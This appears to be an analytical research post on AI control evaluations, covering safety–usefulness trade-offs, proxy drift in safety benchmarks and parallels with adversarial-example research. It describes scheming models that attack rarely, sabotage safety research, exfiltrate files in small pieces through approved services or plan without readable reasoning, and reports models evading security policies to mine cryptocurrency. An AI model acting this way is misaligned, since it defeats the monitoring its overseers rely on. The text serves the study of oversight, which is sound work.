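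*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) describes control as a way to get useful alignment research out of a model even if the model is fairly misaligned. If developers stop using each model they catch scheming, they may get very little research out of misaligned models. They would then have to train a model that isn't scheming or find a safe way to keep using one that is. A good usefulness score is not evidence that they can do either.

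Control researchers reply that a scheming model would attack rarely and otherwise work normally. For example, a model that fixes software bugs and wants to steal data gains nothing by fixing the bugs badly, and bad work might attract attention. If it attacks on one task in 1,000 and does honest work on the rest, it does 99.9% of the work of an honest model. On this view, the usefulness score is a good estimate for both scheming and honest models.

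If the reply were completely right, the usual formula would undervalue deployment because it doesn't count a scheming model's work. Counting that work, and ignoring what is lost when the model is caught, changes the value to U − 100pF. The value of p at which the protocols tie rises only from 0.99% to 1%, but the strict protocol becomes worth using up to p = 45%.

However, the reply holds only until the developer catches an attack. Suppose the model does 200 tasks a day and attacks on one task in 1,000, or about once every five days. If the developer catches the first attack and stops work for 100 days, it gets about 5% of the normal output over those 105 days. If the model attacked on one task in 100,000, it would work for about 500 days before the same pause, and the developer would get about 83% of the normal output. The reply is therefore convincing when the time between attacks is long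 compared with the pause, which might mean less than one attack a year.

If a control evaluation counts both a caught attack and a run without any attack as safe, the red team loses nothing by attacking before the run ends. The policy that determines the safety score may then attack in nearly every run, while the usefulness score comes from a model that almost never attacks. Evaluators could check how much this matters by reporting how often that policy is caught and how much work the model completes beforehand.

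The reply doesn't apply when the harm lies in the work itself. A model can sabotage safety research by producing research that looks sound but isn't, possibly on every task. Its output may be worth far less than an honest model's, even if nobody notices the sabotage. For this threat model, evaluators should measure the value of the work while the red team is attacking. A scheming model might also hold back effort in general, although training could remove much of that on tasks where the developer can check the results.

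### When developers do not trade efficiently

The analysis so far assumes a developer who wants the most safety for a given loss of usefulness. Shlegeris thinks this assumption fits a "rushed reasonable developer", who shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but has to move quickly because of outside pressures such as competition. Such a developer would make good use of better evidence about scheming. In the worked example, evidence that lowered p from 5% to 0.1% would let the developer switch from strict to light and gain about 0.07 units.

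It also follows that this developer would spend more on safety if it became more capable, provided that further progress was worth less and less to it. Shlegeris expects the effect to be weaker in practice because advances spread between companies.

The model can also work when the developer cares less about the risk. Valuable employees might threaten to quit unless the company makes some changes, and the company might agree to changes up to a fixed total cost. If the employees choose the changes, they will pick the ones that give the most safety for that cost. They are also well placed to check that the company keeps its promise, because they work there.

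Shlegeris says the model fails when a developer responds to pressure from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then looks for the easiest way to satisfy those people. Suppose measure X would cut the failure rate by 8 percentage points and measure Y by only 1, for the same loss of usefulness (the numbers are invented). If Y is easy to explain in a press release and X is not, the developer may well choose Y. The frontier would show that this is a mistake for safety, but it would not predict the developer's decision.

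Formal oversight can produce similar distortions. Outside risk assessors have to focus on what they can justify to their audience, so companies will work on that too. Legislators who require particular safety measures must choose them in advance, favour ones that outsiders can verify, and get them past company lobbyists.

A law that capped each company's annual risk of an AI takeover would avoid much of this, since companies could meet the cap in whatever way was least burdensome. Shlegeris thinks such a law is implausible, because regulators who believed the risks were as high as he expects, around 10% or 20% a year, would find them insane and demand much more drastic action than a cap. If a company reported that it was under some legal limit, he would be more inclined to doubt the risk assessment than to complain about the limit.

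For safety measures adopted under this kind of pressure, the post recommends considering political feasibility as well as how much the measures reduce usefulness. Feasibility depends on whether people can understand a demand, which groups support it, and whether outsiders can tell if the company has complied. Shlegeris thinks control does fairly well on the last point because outsiders can evaluate it more robustly than alignment. A regulator could ask for a control evaluation even from a company with no interest in the result, but that company would have a reason to look for the easiest way to raise its score.

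## How the design resists proxy drift

A company can sometimes raise a safety score without making its AI system any safer. This is proxy drift, and the principle behind it is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target (Ulurmak and Kurban, *EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). Control evaluations face this danger too, because Redwood Research wants developers to improve their protocols by repeatedly testing them against such evaluations.

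### How a score loses its connection

Suppose a bank judges its branches by how many thefts they report each year. At first, branches with fewer reports probably have fewer thefts. Once bonuses depend on the number, managers can lower it by preventing theft or by discouraging staff from reporting it. Discouraging reports is easier, so reports fall while thefts continue.

Ulurmak and Kurban use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart's law into four forms. The bank's problem is the causal form, in which people change the measure without changing what it was meant to reflect. In the adversarial form, someone with other aims exploits the measure, like a thief who knows that auditors check transfers above £10,000 and steals £9,000 at a time. In the extremal form, a relationship that holds over the usual range fails outside it. For example, longer reviews might catch more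 attacks until reviewers become bored and lose concentration.

The regressional form can occur without any bad behaviour, because the best score in a group is usually partly due to luck. Suppose a developer tests ten protocols in 100 runs each, and every protocol has a true failure rate of 5%. The lowest of the ten observed rates will average about 2%. If the developer chooses that protocol and publishes its score, the score will overstate the protocol's safety, and a fresh set of runs would show a failure rate of about 5%.

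A suspicious score is not enough to establish which form of proxy drift has occurred, or whether any has, and Ulurmak and Kurban ask for evidence of the mechanism itself. Much of the evidence about AI safety tests shows only that the tests allow drift, not that drift has happened.

### Evidence from safety benchmarks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) test only known risks that the designers defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of prompts that have tricked models before. Another 33 search for new forms of a known risk, often by red-teaming, and only seven go beyond that. Of all the benchmarks, 89% use fixed data. A developer could train a model until it passes everything on a fixed list and still know little about how it handles other prompts.

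The review also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. Such a measure can count five rude answers the same as five sets of instructions for making a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines.

Yu and colleagues call the typical safety benchmark score a proxy of a proxy. Designers turn the idea of safety into scenarios, then turn the model's answers into a number. Usually nobody has checked how that number relates to harm outside the test, so halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm to users. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and present their exact counts as indicative. They studied how people build these tests, so their figures do not show how many scores have drifted.

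Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how easily a particular score can go wrong. They ran four benchmarks for AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks) on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model labels each of 571 records of agents at work as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

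A program that answers "unsafe" every time flags all the unsafe records, and 52.7% of its flags are correct because that is the proportion of unsafe records in the set. Its F1 is therefore

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

The constant answer scores higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini, the model best at recognising safe records, got 97% of them right but scored only 0.70. Under balanced accuracy, which weights the two kinds of record equally, the constant answer would score 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. The audit does not show that any developer has exploited F1, but training a model to increase its F1 score could produce one that simply flags more records as unsafe.

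When Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three of the benchmarks, each benchmark ranked them differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, did best on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge it did worst at recognising safe records, getting only 4% of them right. The benchmarks can disagree and still be valid because they test different behaviours, but the disagreement lets a developer who wants a good safety score choose the benchmark on which its model does best.

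AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well by being incompetent. Control evaluators count failed attacks the same way deliberately, because they want to know whether an attack would succeed.

A chance result nearly misled Wang and colleagues. With seven models, there appeared to be a trade-off between AgentHarm and recognising safe records, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of the random groups of seven they drew from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

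In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether a safety score measures any single thing. They adopted a strict account of construct validity, under which a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. They looked for a tendency in models to refuse dangerous requests, using published results for 81 models on HELM Safety, a Stanford test suite.

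Four of the suite's five datasets seemed to target this tendency. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every item, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%, so the results were of little use for comparing models. Such saturation is common; Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found it to be high or very high in 29.

The remaining dataset, HarmBench, had 398 usable items and a pass rate of 67%. If one tendency explained the answers, then a single number for each model, together with facts about each item such as its difficulty, should predict which items the model passes. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to 80% of the answers and predicted the rest. The best version with a single tendency had a prediction error of 0.322 (log-loss, where lower is better). A version with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests within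 a longer context and requests for copyrighted text had an error of 0.258, and its error was lower in all five random splits of the data. Copyright explained only part of the difference. With the copyright items removed, a version with two tendencies still had a lower error than a version with one (0.278 compared with 0.293).

The researchers suggest that copyright is different because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. A developer could therefore raise its HarmBench score by training a model that has memorised fewer song lyrics, without making it more likely to refuse help with a weapon. The finding applies to HELM's version of HarmBench, in which two AI models judged the answers. Many of the 81 models also come from the same few developers.

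### Sparse autoencoders

In interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, researchers dropped a measure after testing it against practical use. They were studying sparse autoencoders, which translate a network's activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The hope is that each feature will match a concept people understand. Nobody knows which concepts a network uses, so researchers often judged an autoencoder by how few features it needed and how accurately it could rebuild the original activity from them.

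Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried autoencoders on the practical task of detecting when a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The team trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the network's activity, scored 0.999 on the new examples, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Detectors that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. Detectors that used about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on the new examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

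The team cut back its basic research on autoencoders and recommended that the field spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between using few features and reconstructing accurately. It also described how another common measure, the average interpretability of the features, could mislead. An autoencoder could have an excellent average because a huge number of its features each stand for one pair of words, even if a few uninterpretable features do nearly all the reconstruction.

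This was one task, and Smith and colleagues were unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should have beaten the probe. They also found autoencoders useful for spotting flaws in their own data. The case still shows that scores can improve for years without establishing whether a tool is useful for its purpose, and that a direct test can help answer that question. It is not a clean example of Goodhart's law, because nobody showed that optimising the measures made the tools worse.

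The team kept using proxies afterwards. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it now measures progress on proxy tasks that it chooses for their connection to making advanced AI go well. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's Neel Nanda recommends starting from a goal, such as making models believe that nobody is testing them, then finding a related task that researchers can study today.

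*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the new approach, mostly agrees with it but objects that it provides no way to notice when a proxy task has stopped tracking its goal. The review's own example shows how hard this can be to notice. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 0% for misalignment on one test but 8% when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested.

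### The case for control evaluations

The argument that control evaluations resist drift has three premises:

1. The safety score counts the harm itself.
2. The red team adapts its attack to each new protocol, so the blue team cannot win by fitting a fixed test.
3. Evaluators score usefulness as well, so a protocol that blocks everything does not win.

If all three held completely, a developer could improve its scores only by making harm rarer under the best available attack or by getting more work done. It should want both anyway, so optimising the scores would do no damage.

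Control evaluators also avoid much of the problem that Stewart and colleagues found. A safety score measures how often an event happens under stated conditions, so evaluators do not have to show that it reflects a hidden attribute. The problem would return if they averaged the scores for several harms, such as data theft and sabotage, into one number.

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks agrees that control is by design better suited than alignment to measurable progress. He describes control researchers' job as ensuring that scheming AIs fail to cause harm, "as measured in standard testbed settings". This is a large qualification, because designing a testbed involves many choices that can reintroduce proxy drift.

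### Counting the harm itself

Evaluators cannot let a red team really steal a company's secrets or wreck its servers, so they count a stand-in outcome, such as a file arriving at a dummy address. The blue team can then optimise against the stand-in.

An adaptive red team can't make up for a narrow definition of harm. Suppose the red team gets a file to the dummy address in 12% of runs, and the rate falls to 2% after the blue team blocks large transfers to unfamiliar addresses. A real attacker might still get the file out in small pieces through an approved service. If evaluators count only arrivals at the dummy address, the red team has no reason to try this, and most of the improvement may not be real. If they count any way of getting the file out, the red team will switch to the approved service, and those successes will count in the score.

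Control evaluators also reduce each run to a pass or a failure, as most of the benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review do. The threat model sets the threshold for failure, and that threshold can become a target. Suppose a company's evaluators count a run as a failure if it ends with more than 50 wrong records. The blue team could add a rule that halts the AI system once it has changed 50 records that nobody has checked. The failure rate would fall to zero, but a scheming model could still corrupt 50 records in every run, or 50,000 over 1,000 runs. The rule may still be an improvement if attackers used to corrupt far more. Evaluators could show the remaining harm by reporting the average number of wrong records alongside the failure rate.

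A threat model also specifies its risk in advance. In Yu and colleagues' classification, a control evaluation probably belongs with the 33 benchmarks that search for new forms of a known risk, because the red team looks for unknown ways to cause a known outcome. Searching this way is better than using a fixed list of prompts, but evaluators will still miss an outcome that nobody thought to include in the threat model.

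### An attacker that adapts

The red team is the design's strongest protection against proxy drift. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* describes a red team that can see the inputs and keep revising its attack policy. This makes the adversarial form of Goodhart's law part of the test, since the red team's job is to find failures that a protocol's good score might not reveal. In an ordinary benchmark, the designers write the questions once, and developers can fit their models to those questions for as long as they like.

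This protection lasts only while the attacks are new. Red-teaming takes skilled work, so a research group might save the attacks from one project and use them to test later protocols. Here is how that could go, with invented numbers:

| Version of the protocol | Failure rate with saved attacks | Failure rate with new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 9% |
| 3 | 1% | 8% |

The developer has removed nine tenths of the risk judging by the saved attacks, but only a fifth judging by the new ones. Similarly, in research on adversarial examples, defences that stopped known attacks repeatedly failed against new ones.

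The gap between the two columns is also a rough measure of drift. Control researchers can therefore occasionally bring in a fresh red team and compare the results, which helps address the problem that *Balancing Rigor and Utility* raised for interpretability. However, a weak red team would find few new attacks, making the gap look smaller than it is.

No one seems to have counted how often control researchers reuse attacks, but 89% of safety benchmarks use fixed data, which suggests that reuse could easily become a habit. Researchers also have a good reason to reuse attacks, since papers that test their protocols against the same attacks are easier to compare. Researchers who want both comparable results and protection from drift need to report results against both reused and new attacks.

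In the comments on his post, Marks guesses why a control researcher expects control to be easier to measure than alignment once systems pose a real risk. The researcher may think that control evaluations largely test capability, so evaluators can run the same static set on each new generation of models. Marks does not say whether he agrees. The argument seems right for the tasks in the set, but a static set of attacks would lose the main advantage of a red team.

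Red teamers are easier to reuse than their attacks. A red team that already knows the protocol makes a control evaluation harder to pass, and so more informative. In alignment auditing, by contrast, investigators search a model for a hidden flaw, so someone who already knows the flaw can't usefully take the test again.

### Scoring usefulness on convenient tasks

A program that answers "unsafe" every time does well on R-Judge because F1 gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. Similarly, a protocol that blocks everything gets a perfect safety score in a control evaluation, but its usefulness score is zero, so anyone who looks at both scores will not mistake it for a good protocol.

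But evaluators measure usefulness on a set of tasks, and they have good reasons to choose ones that are short and easy to mark. Suppose they use 100 bug fixes, none of which needs internet access. The blue team cuts off the internet, the failure rate drops to 1%, and usefulness stays at 0.98. But 30% of the company's real tasks need the internet, so usefulness there is at most about 0.69. The company's engineers complain, and somebody turns the internet back on. The 1% failure rate doesn't apply to the protocol now in use, so the poor choice of tasks for measuring usefulness has also undermined the safety score.

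Good test environments take a lot of work to build. Marks reports that his team had only one high-quality environment for open-ended alignment audits and had to both develop and test its auditing agents on it, which he calls "a massive no-no". He estimates that building the model used in that environment took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though he thinks a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3 months. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, commenting on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, says his largest concern is that the testbeds will be quite different from the cases of misalignment that worry him most, so improving scores on them won't be very useful. He was discussing alignment audits, but the same problem applies to control researchers who rely on one convenient set of tasks.

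### The "North Star" objection

In the same discussion, Richard Ngo argues that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. He says that if physicists after Galileo had picked a number to improve, they would have missed most of the later progress, because they had no idea which numbers mattered. Marks accepts that bad metrics are worse than none, but replies that critics should explain what is wrong with the particular metric being proposed.

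*The Changing North Star of AI Control* makes this kind of complaint about control. Its author, who writes as reinthal, had spent three months on a project that combined protocols to improve the trade-off between safety and usefulness. The post compares the safety–usefulness frontier to the measures researchers used for sparse autoencoders. It argues that researchers can optimise the frontier and publish the results, but that the frontier is only loosely connected to how fast a developer can catch a scheming model in real use.

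According to the post, the technical work ends when a protocol catches an attack, but staff must then investigate, tell their superiors and wait for legal review. This may take weeks, during which the model keeps acting. The post therefore argues that researchers should concentrate on shortening the time a harmful model has to act. It also recommends intervening earlier, and cites an incident that Alibaba reported in December 2025, in which models got around security policies during training and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba found and stopped this before release.

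The comparison with autoencoders is a little unfair, because a safety score counts harmful events or close stand-ins for them, while the number of features in an autoencoder has no obvious connection to harm. But Google DeepMind's team could check its tools against a practical task, and control researchers have no record of real scheming models to check their scores against.

One reply to the post is that control will matter mostly for future models that scheme, so its small benefit today is no argument against it. reinthal accepts that preparing for such models has merit, and describes the time taken to stop a model as another measure, "linked to the safety-usefulness frontier". The control researcher whose reasoning Marks tried to guess said their group was drawn to control mainly because there will be a number to optimise once systems pose a real risk, and that control's advantage over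 alignment is smaller today. On this view, today's frontier is practice for a later test. It is therefore a proxy by its defenders' own account, but they never meant it to measure how much safer current deployments are.

A simple calculation with invented inputs shows how much the delay could matter. Suppose a scheming model attacks once a day, and an attack succeeds whenever the protocol misses it. After the first catch, the developer takes some time to withdraw the model, which keeps attacking daily until then. The table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds before the model is withdrawn, for protocols that miss 2% and 10% of attacks.

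| Time from first catch to withdrawal | Protocol misses 2% | Protocol misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% |
| 1 day | 4% | 19% |
| 7 days | 15% | 57% |
| 30 days | 47% | 96% |

The top row shows the results of an evaluation that assumes the danger ends at the first catch. If withdrawal actually takes 30 days, the better protocol fails 47% of the time instead of 2%, which makes it much more dangerous than the worse protocol with withdrawal after a day. The post's claim that the delay can matter more than the difference between two protocols is therefore correct. But the share of attacks that a protocol misses still matters a great deal at any given delay.

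Evaluators could fix this by changing what they count, without changing the formula for the safety score. They could treat the procedure for withdrawing a model as part of the deployment protocol and continue each run until the model has lost its access. The failure rate would then be 47%, and a developer could improve its position on the frontier by withdrawing models faster. The same fix works for incidents during training, since a training run is also a use of an AI system and can have its own protocol and evaluation.

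Replacing the frontier with the time to withdrawal would create a new target that developers could game. A developer could reduce the time to almost nothing by cutting off the model at every alarm, but it would lose a lot of work to false alarms. It could also raise the alarm only for blatant attacks, which need little investigation, but it would miss the rest. Evaluators would still have to measure missed attacks and usefulness to detect either trick.

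The delay is harder to include in practice than in the formula, because nobody can repeat a legal review thousands of times the way a red team can repeat an attack on software. A company could at least hold occasional unannounced drills, in which evaluators report a staged attack and time how long staff take to shut the model off.

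## A precedent in research on adversarial examples

Before control evaluations existed, researchers studying image classifiers had built a safety metric around an explicit attacker. It measures how well a classifier performs under the worst attack that a set of rules permits. Thousands of papers used those rules, although few if any real attackers would have had a reason to follow them.

### The small-distance rule

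An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system err. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a tabby cat that a classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the pixels, the classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence.

To test defences against such attacks, researchers had to limit what the attacker could do, since an attacker who could replace the cat with a picture of guacamole would always win. The standard rule lets the attacker change an image by at most a small distance ε. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a common choice of ε is 8/255. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, so the attacker can raise or lower each value by up to 8. Other versions of the rule limit how many values the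 attacker changes, or the overall size of the change.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under the worst permitted change:

Robust accuracy = (images that keep their correct label under every change of size ε or less) / (all images tested)

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an ordinary classifier that labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. On the public leaderboard presented in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the top model in 2021 labeled 92.23% of unaltered images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. The 66.56% is an upper bound, since researchers run only a few strong attacks and count the images that the model still labels correctly.

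The definition resembles the worst-case failure rate of a control evaluation, with the worst attack chosen separately for each image.

### Looking for an attacker who would obey the rule

Many papers on defences were presented as security research. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, took that framing seriously and looked for real attackers to whom the rule would apply. They classified attackers by their goals, their knowledge, the actions open to them and the order in which attacker and defender move.

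An attacker may need one particular error, such as a camera mistaking the attacker for a certain employee, or may be satisfied with any error. Some attackers know everything about the model, while others can only submit inputs and see the labels, perhaps a limited number of times. It also matters who acts first, because a defender who has already seen the attacks can train a new model on them. In spam filtering, attackers and defenders take turns indefinitely.

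The classification is most detailed on the attacker's actions:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody could notice | None found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | Streaming a pay-per-view match illegally |
| Any input that would not look suspicious | Getting past face-recognition cameras and security guards in disguise |
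| Any input with the required content | Sending spam or malware |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In the pay-per-view example, a pirate streams a boxing match to people who have not paid for it, and an automated system tries to recognise the match so the stream can be shut down. The pirate has to start from this video because it is the one the audience wants, but can crop the picture, put a large border around it or film a television screen. Viewers will notice these changes but tolerate them, because they also want the stream to stay up. The pirate doesn't need to keep the changes small, so a defence that works only against small changes is of little use.

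Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers used the standard rule, but they knew of none that applied it to securing a real system. They could not find a product or service where an attacker would need to make changes nobody could notice. Even for such an attacker, distance would be a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but the distance is usually large because so many pixel values change.

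The papers' own examples didn't fit the rule well either. In a common one, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misses it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier makes a mistake. This would take about 19 images on average against the ordinary classifier above, but about 13 against the top model on the leaderboard, because that model makes more mistakes on such images. A model can therefore have much higher robust accuracy than another and still be easier to fool. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers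 who followed the rule were present at least 7.1% of the time.

The researchers tested the best defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defence under the standard rule, but its accuracy fell to zero when the attacker could freely change the background of an image, provided that the digit stayed legible. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the classifier, after a median of six attempts.

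The search for realistic examples was informal. Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches and accept that a real use for the rule might still emerge. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, also disagreed with part of the argument about ordinary mistakes, because he thought security depends on how easy errors are to find and repeat as well as how common they are. This seems right, and it weakens the argument from the test set attack, since an attacker who can cause the same error every time is more dangerous than one who has to wait for an error to occur by chance. But it does not provide a realistic example of an attacker who has to keep the changes small.

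People usually defend the rule as a minimum standard. Carlini and colleagues concede that it is "highly limited", but argue that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too. If the small changes preserve the picture's content, the pirate could use both these and larger ones, and so does at least as well as an attacker limited by the rule. A bad score is therefore informative, but the MNIST experiment showed that a good score may not be.

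### Why the rule spread anyway

Goodfellow had helped to introduce the rule a few years earlier as a toy problem that would be easy to score. If a small enough change never alters what a picture shows, a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, and researchers can score a classifier's answers without anyone checking the pictures. They hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems, but according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions mostly optimised the metric directly and did not seem to carry over.

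In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) recalls that several earlier papers never defined what they meant by a "close" image, or used unusual measures of distance. His own paper presented an attack that worked for all the common measures, and he thinks this helped make them standard. He regrets not saying that other kinds of attack matter, since a real attacker can often make very large changes or submit an entirely new input.

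Once researchers shared a rule, they could compare their results. By the time of *RobustBench*, there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked. Croce and colleagues responded by fixing ε, running the same four attacks on every model and publishing the scores of more than 120 models. They excluded some kinds of defence, including classifiers that make random choices, because no standard attack could test them reliably. Excluding them made the scores more trustworthy, but the method of measurement then partly determined which defences could be included.

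The philosopher Thomas Kuhn described how scientists come to share problems of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that, in normal periods, a paradigm gives scientists puzzles and the tools to solve them. For Kuhn, a puzzle doesn't have to be important, but scientists must be able to assume it has a solution. He warned that a paradigm can cut researchers off from socially important problems that they can't state as puzzles.

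The small-distance rule fits this account fairly well. The altered cat does not fool people, so researchers had some reason to think that a classifier could learn to resist such changes too. They also had a good way to check a defence, by calculating from the model's internals which small changes would most increase its error. Researchers had no such puzzle in the pirate's video, because nobody could write a formula for the changes an audience would tolerate.

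### How researchers judge the metric now

The puzzle has proved very hard. Carlini's talk shows the best scores on CIFAR-10 rising steadily until about 2020 and then levelling off, despite more than 9,000 papers. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes resistance to small changes as a largely unsolved "toy" problem.

The choice of ε also affects the results a great deal. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied ε in *Adversarial Frontiers*, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places in the ranking under one measure of distance. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise reports that robustness at one value of ε does not carry over to another. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences over a range of values. This removes an arbitrary choice, but the scoring is still the attacker's only incentive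 to keep changes small.

The standard attacks also look unrealistic from the defender's side. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple software could detect nearly all the altered images at an ε of 8/255. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about systems that detect intruders on a computer network, cites earlier researchers who found no concrete evidence that a real intruder had ever evaded detection by using a model's internals to calculate what to change. Real intruders rarely have access to those internals, and simpler methods suit them better.

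But researchers who moved on to chatbots and other language models now wish they still had the old rule. An attacker can type anything into a chatbot, so there is no obvious distance to limit, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Rando and colleagues argue that this makes the new problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. They see little hope for progress on these vaguer problems if researchers cannot make progress on a carefully defined one.

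Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reach a similar conclusion, even though they attribute much of the earlier lack of progress to a narrow focus on benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation. They suggest studying simple failures, such as whether an attacker can get a model to use slurs, because these are much easier to recognise than harm in general. They acknowledge the main objection to their proposal, that simple tests can create a false sense of security. For example, image classifiers that did well under the distance rule have failed when someone changed only the colours.

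Rando and colleagues propose that each paper state whether it studies a real security problem or aims to advance scientific understanding, and that it be judged accordingly. Gilmer and colleagues asked for much the same in 2018. On what seems the best reading of the history, robust accuracy measures a real difference between human and machine vision, and people went wrong mainly when they took it as a measure of security.

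Salvatore and colleagues use it in the scientific way. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the space of possible images has 3,072 dimensions. They estimate that the images an ordinary network confidently labels as cats fill about 3,060 of these dimensions, while natural pictures of cats fill only about 20. Almost any image is therefore close to one the network would call a cat. Across 18 networks, the confidently labeled images tended to fill fewer dimensions when robust accuracy was higher. They recommend adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for alignment, which is a new reason to use the old rule.

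### How far the comparison with control holds

Unlike a control evaluation, the distance rule doesn't specify a deployment or an unacceptable outcome, so researchers who use it count a misclassified picture of a cat as a failure whether or not the mistake would harm anyone.

The deployment also gives evaluators a reason for the limits they place on the attacker, so they don't have to choose a number like 8/255. For example, if an AI system can use a company's email, the red team can use it too. The distance rule excludes knocking down the stop sign, but a control red team should look for that kind of shortcut.

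Naming a deployment also means that evaluators test the whole system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested printed patches designed to hide road signs from the cameras of four commercial car models. Only 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack method worked (about 7%), compared with an average success rate of 52% in the original papers. One likely reason is that the cars keep a sign in memory once they detect it, so a patch fails if the camera detects the sign even once. Earlier tests missed this effect because they covered only the recognition model.

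These advantages depend on the threat model continuing to describe a deployment that somebody runs or plans to run. Researchers who want to compare protocols have the same reason to fix their rules as Croce and colleagues had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research group tests protocols on the assumption that staff can review 20 of every 100 outputs, because that is what one company can afford. Protocol X, which relies on review, fails in 3% of runs, and Protocol Y, which relies on restricted permissions, fails in 6%. Two years later, the company's AI systems produce ten times as much work, and staff can review only 2 of every 100 outputs. X now fails in 25% of runs, while Y still fails in 6%. If the researchers keep the old limit so that new results stay comparable with old ones, they will still rank X first.

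They could report failure rates for a range of review limits, much as Scionis and colleagues do for ε, so that readers could see where the ranking changes. But this helps only with assumptions that somebody thought to vary. If the company has since given its AI systems access to customers' accounts, a test without accounts will miss the new danger at every review limit.

To find such gaps, control researchers would have to regularly compare the rules of the test with a real system, as Gilmer and colleagues did. Gilmer and colleagues could also look at how spammers and pirates behave, whereas control researchers cannot yet observe real schemers. They can still check the permissions, tasks and staffing of the deployment. A developer testing its own protocol can do this fairly easily, but an outside group using a public set of tasks may not know when the developer's practice has changed.

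## Which attacker the threat model assumes

In most control evaluations, the red team plays a scheming model that knows the protocol and plans its attack well. Developers may never face this attacker. Similarly, much research on adversarial examples assumes an attacker who makes only small changes to an image, but few people who want to fool a camera have a reason to limit themselves this way. Real schemers might be much weaker than the red team, and the safety score would then be too low. Models might also do serious harm without scheming, and a control evaluation could miss that harm.

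### Why evaluators assume a strong attacker

In *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research lists the assumptions behind much of his work. The simulated attacker is always trying to defeat the safety measures and knows exactly which ones are in use. It knows a lot about the tasks it will receive, and it can work out a strategy without leaving readable reasoning. All copies of the model follow the same plan, even if that plan is to attack on a random one in 10,000 tasks.

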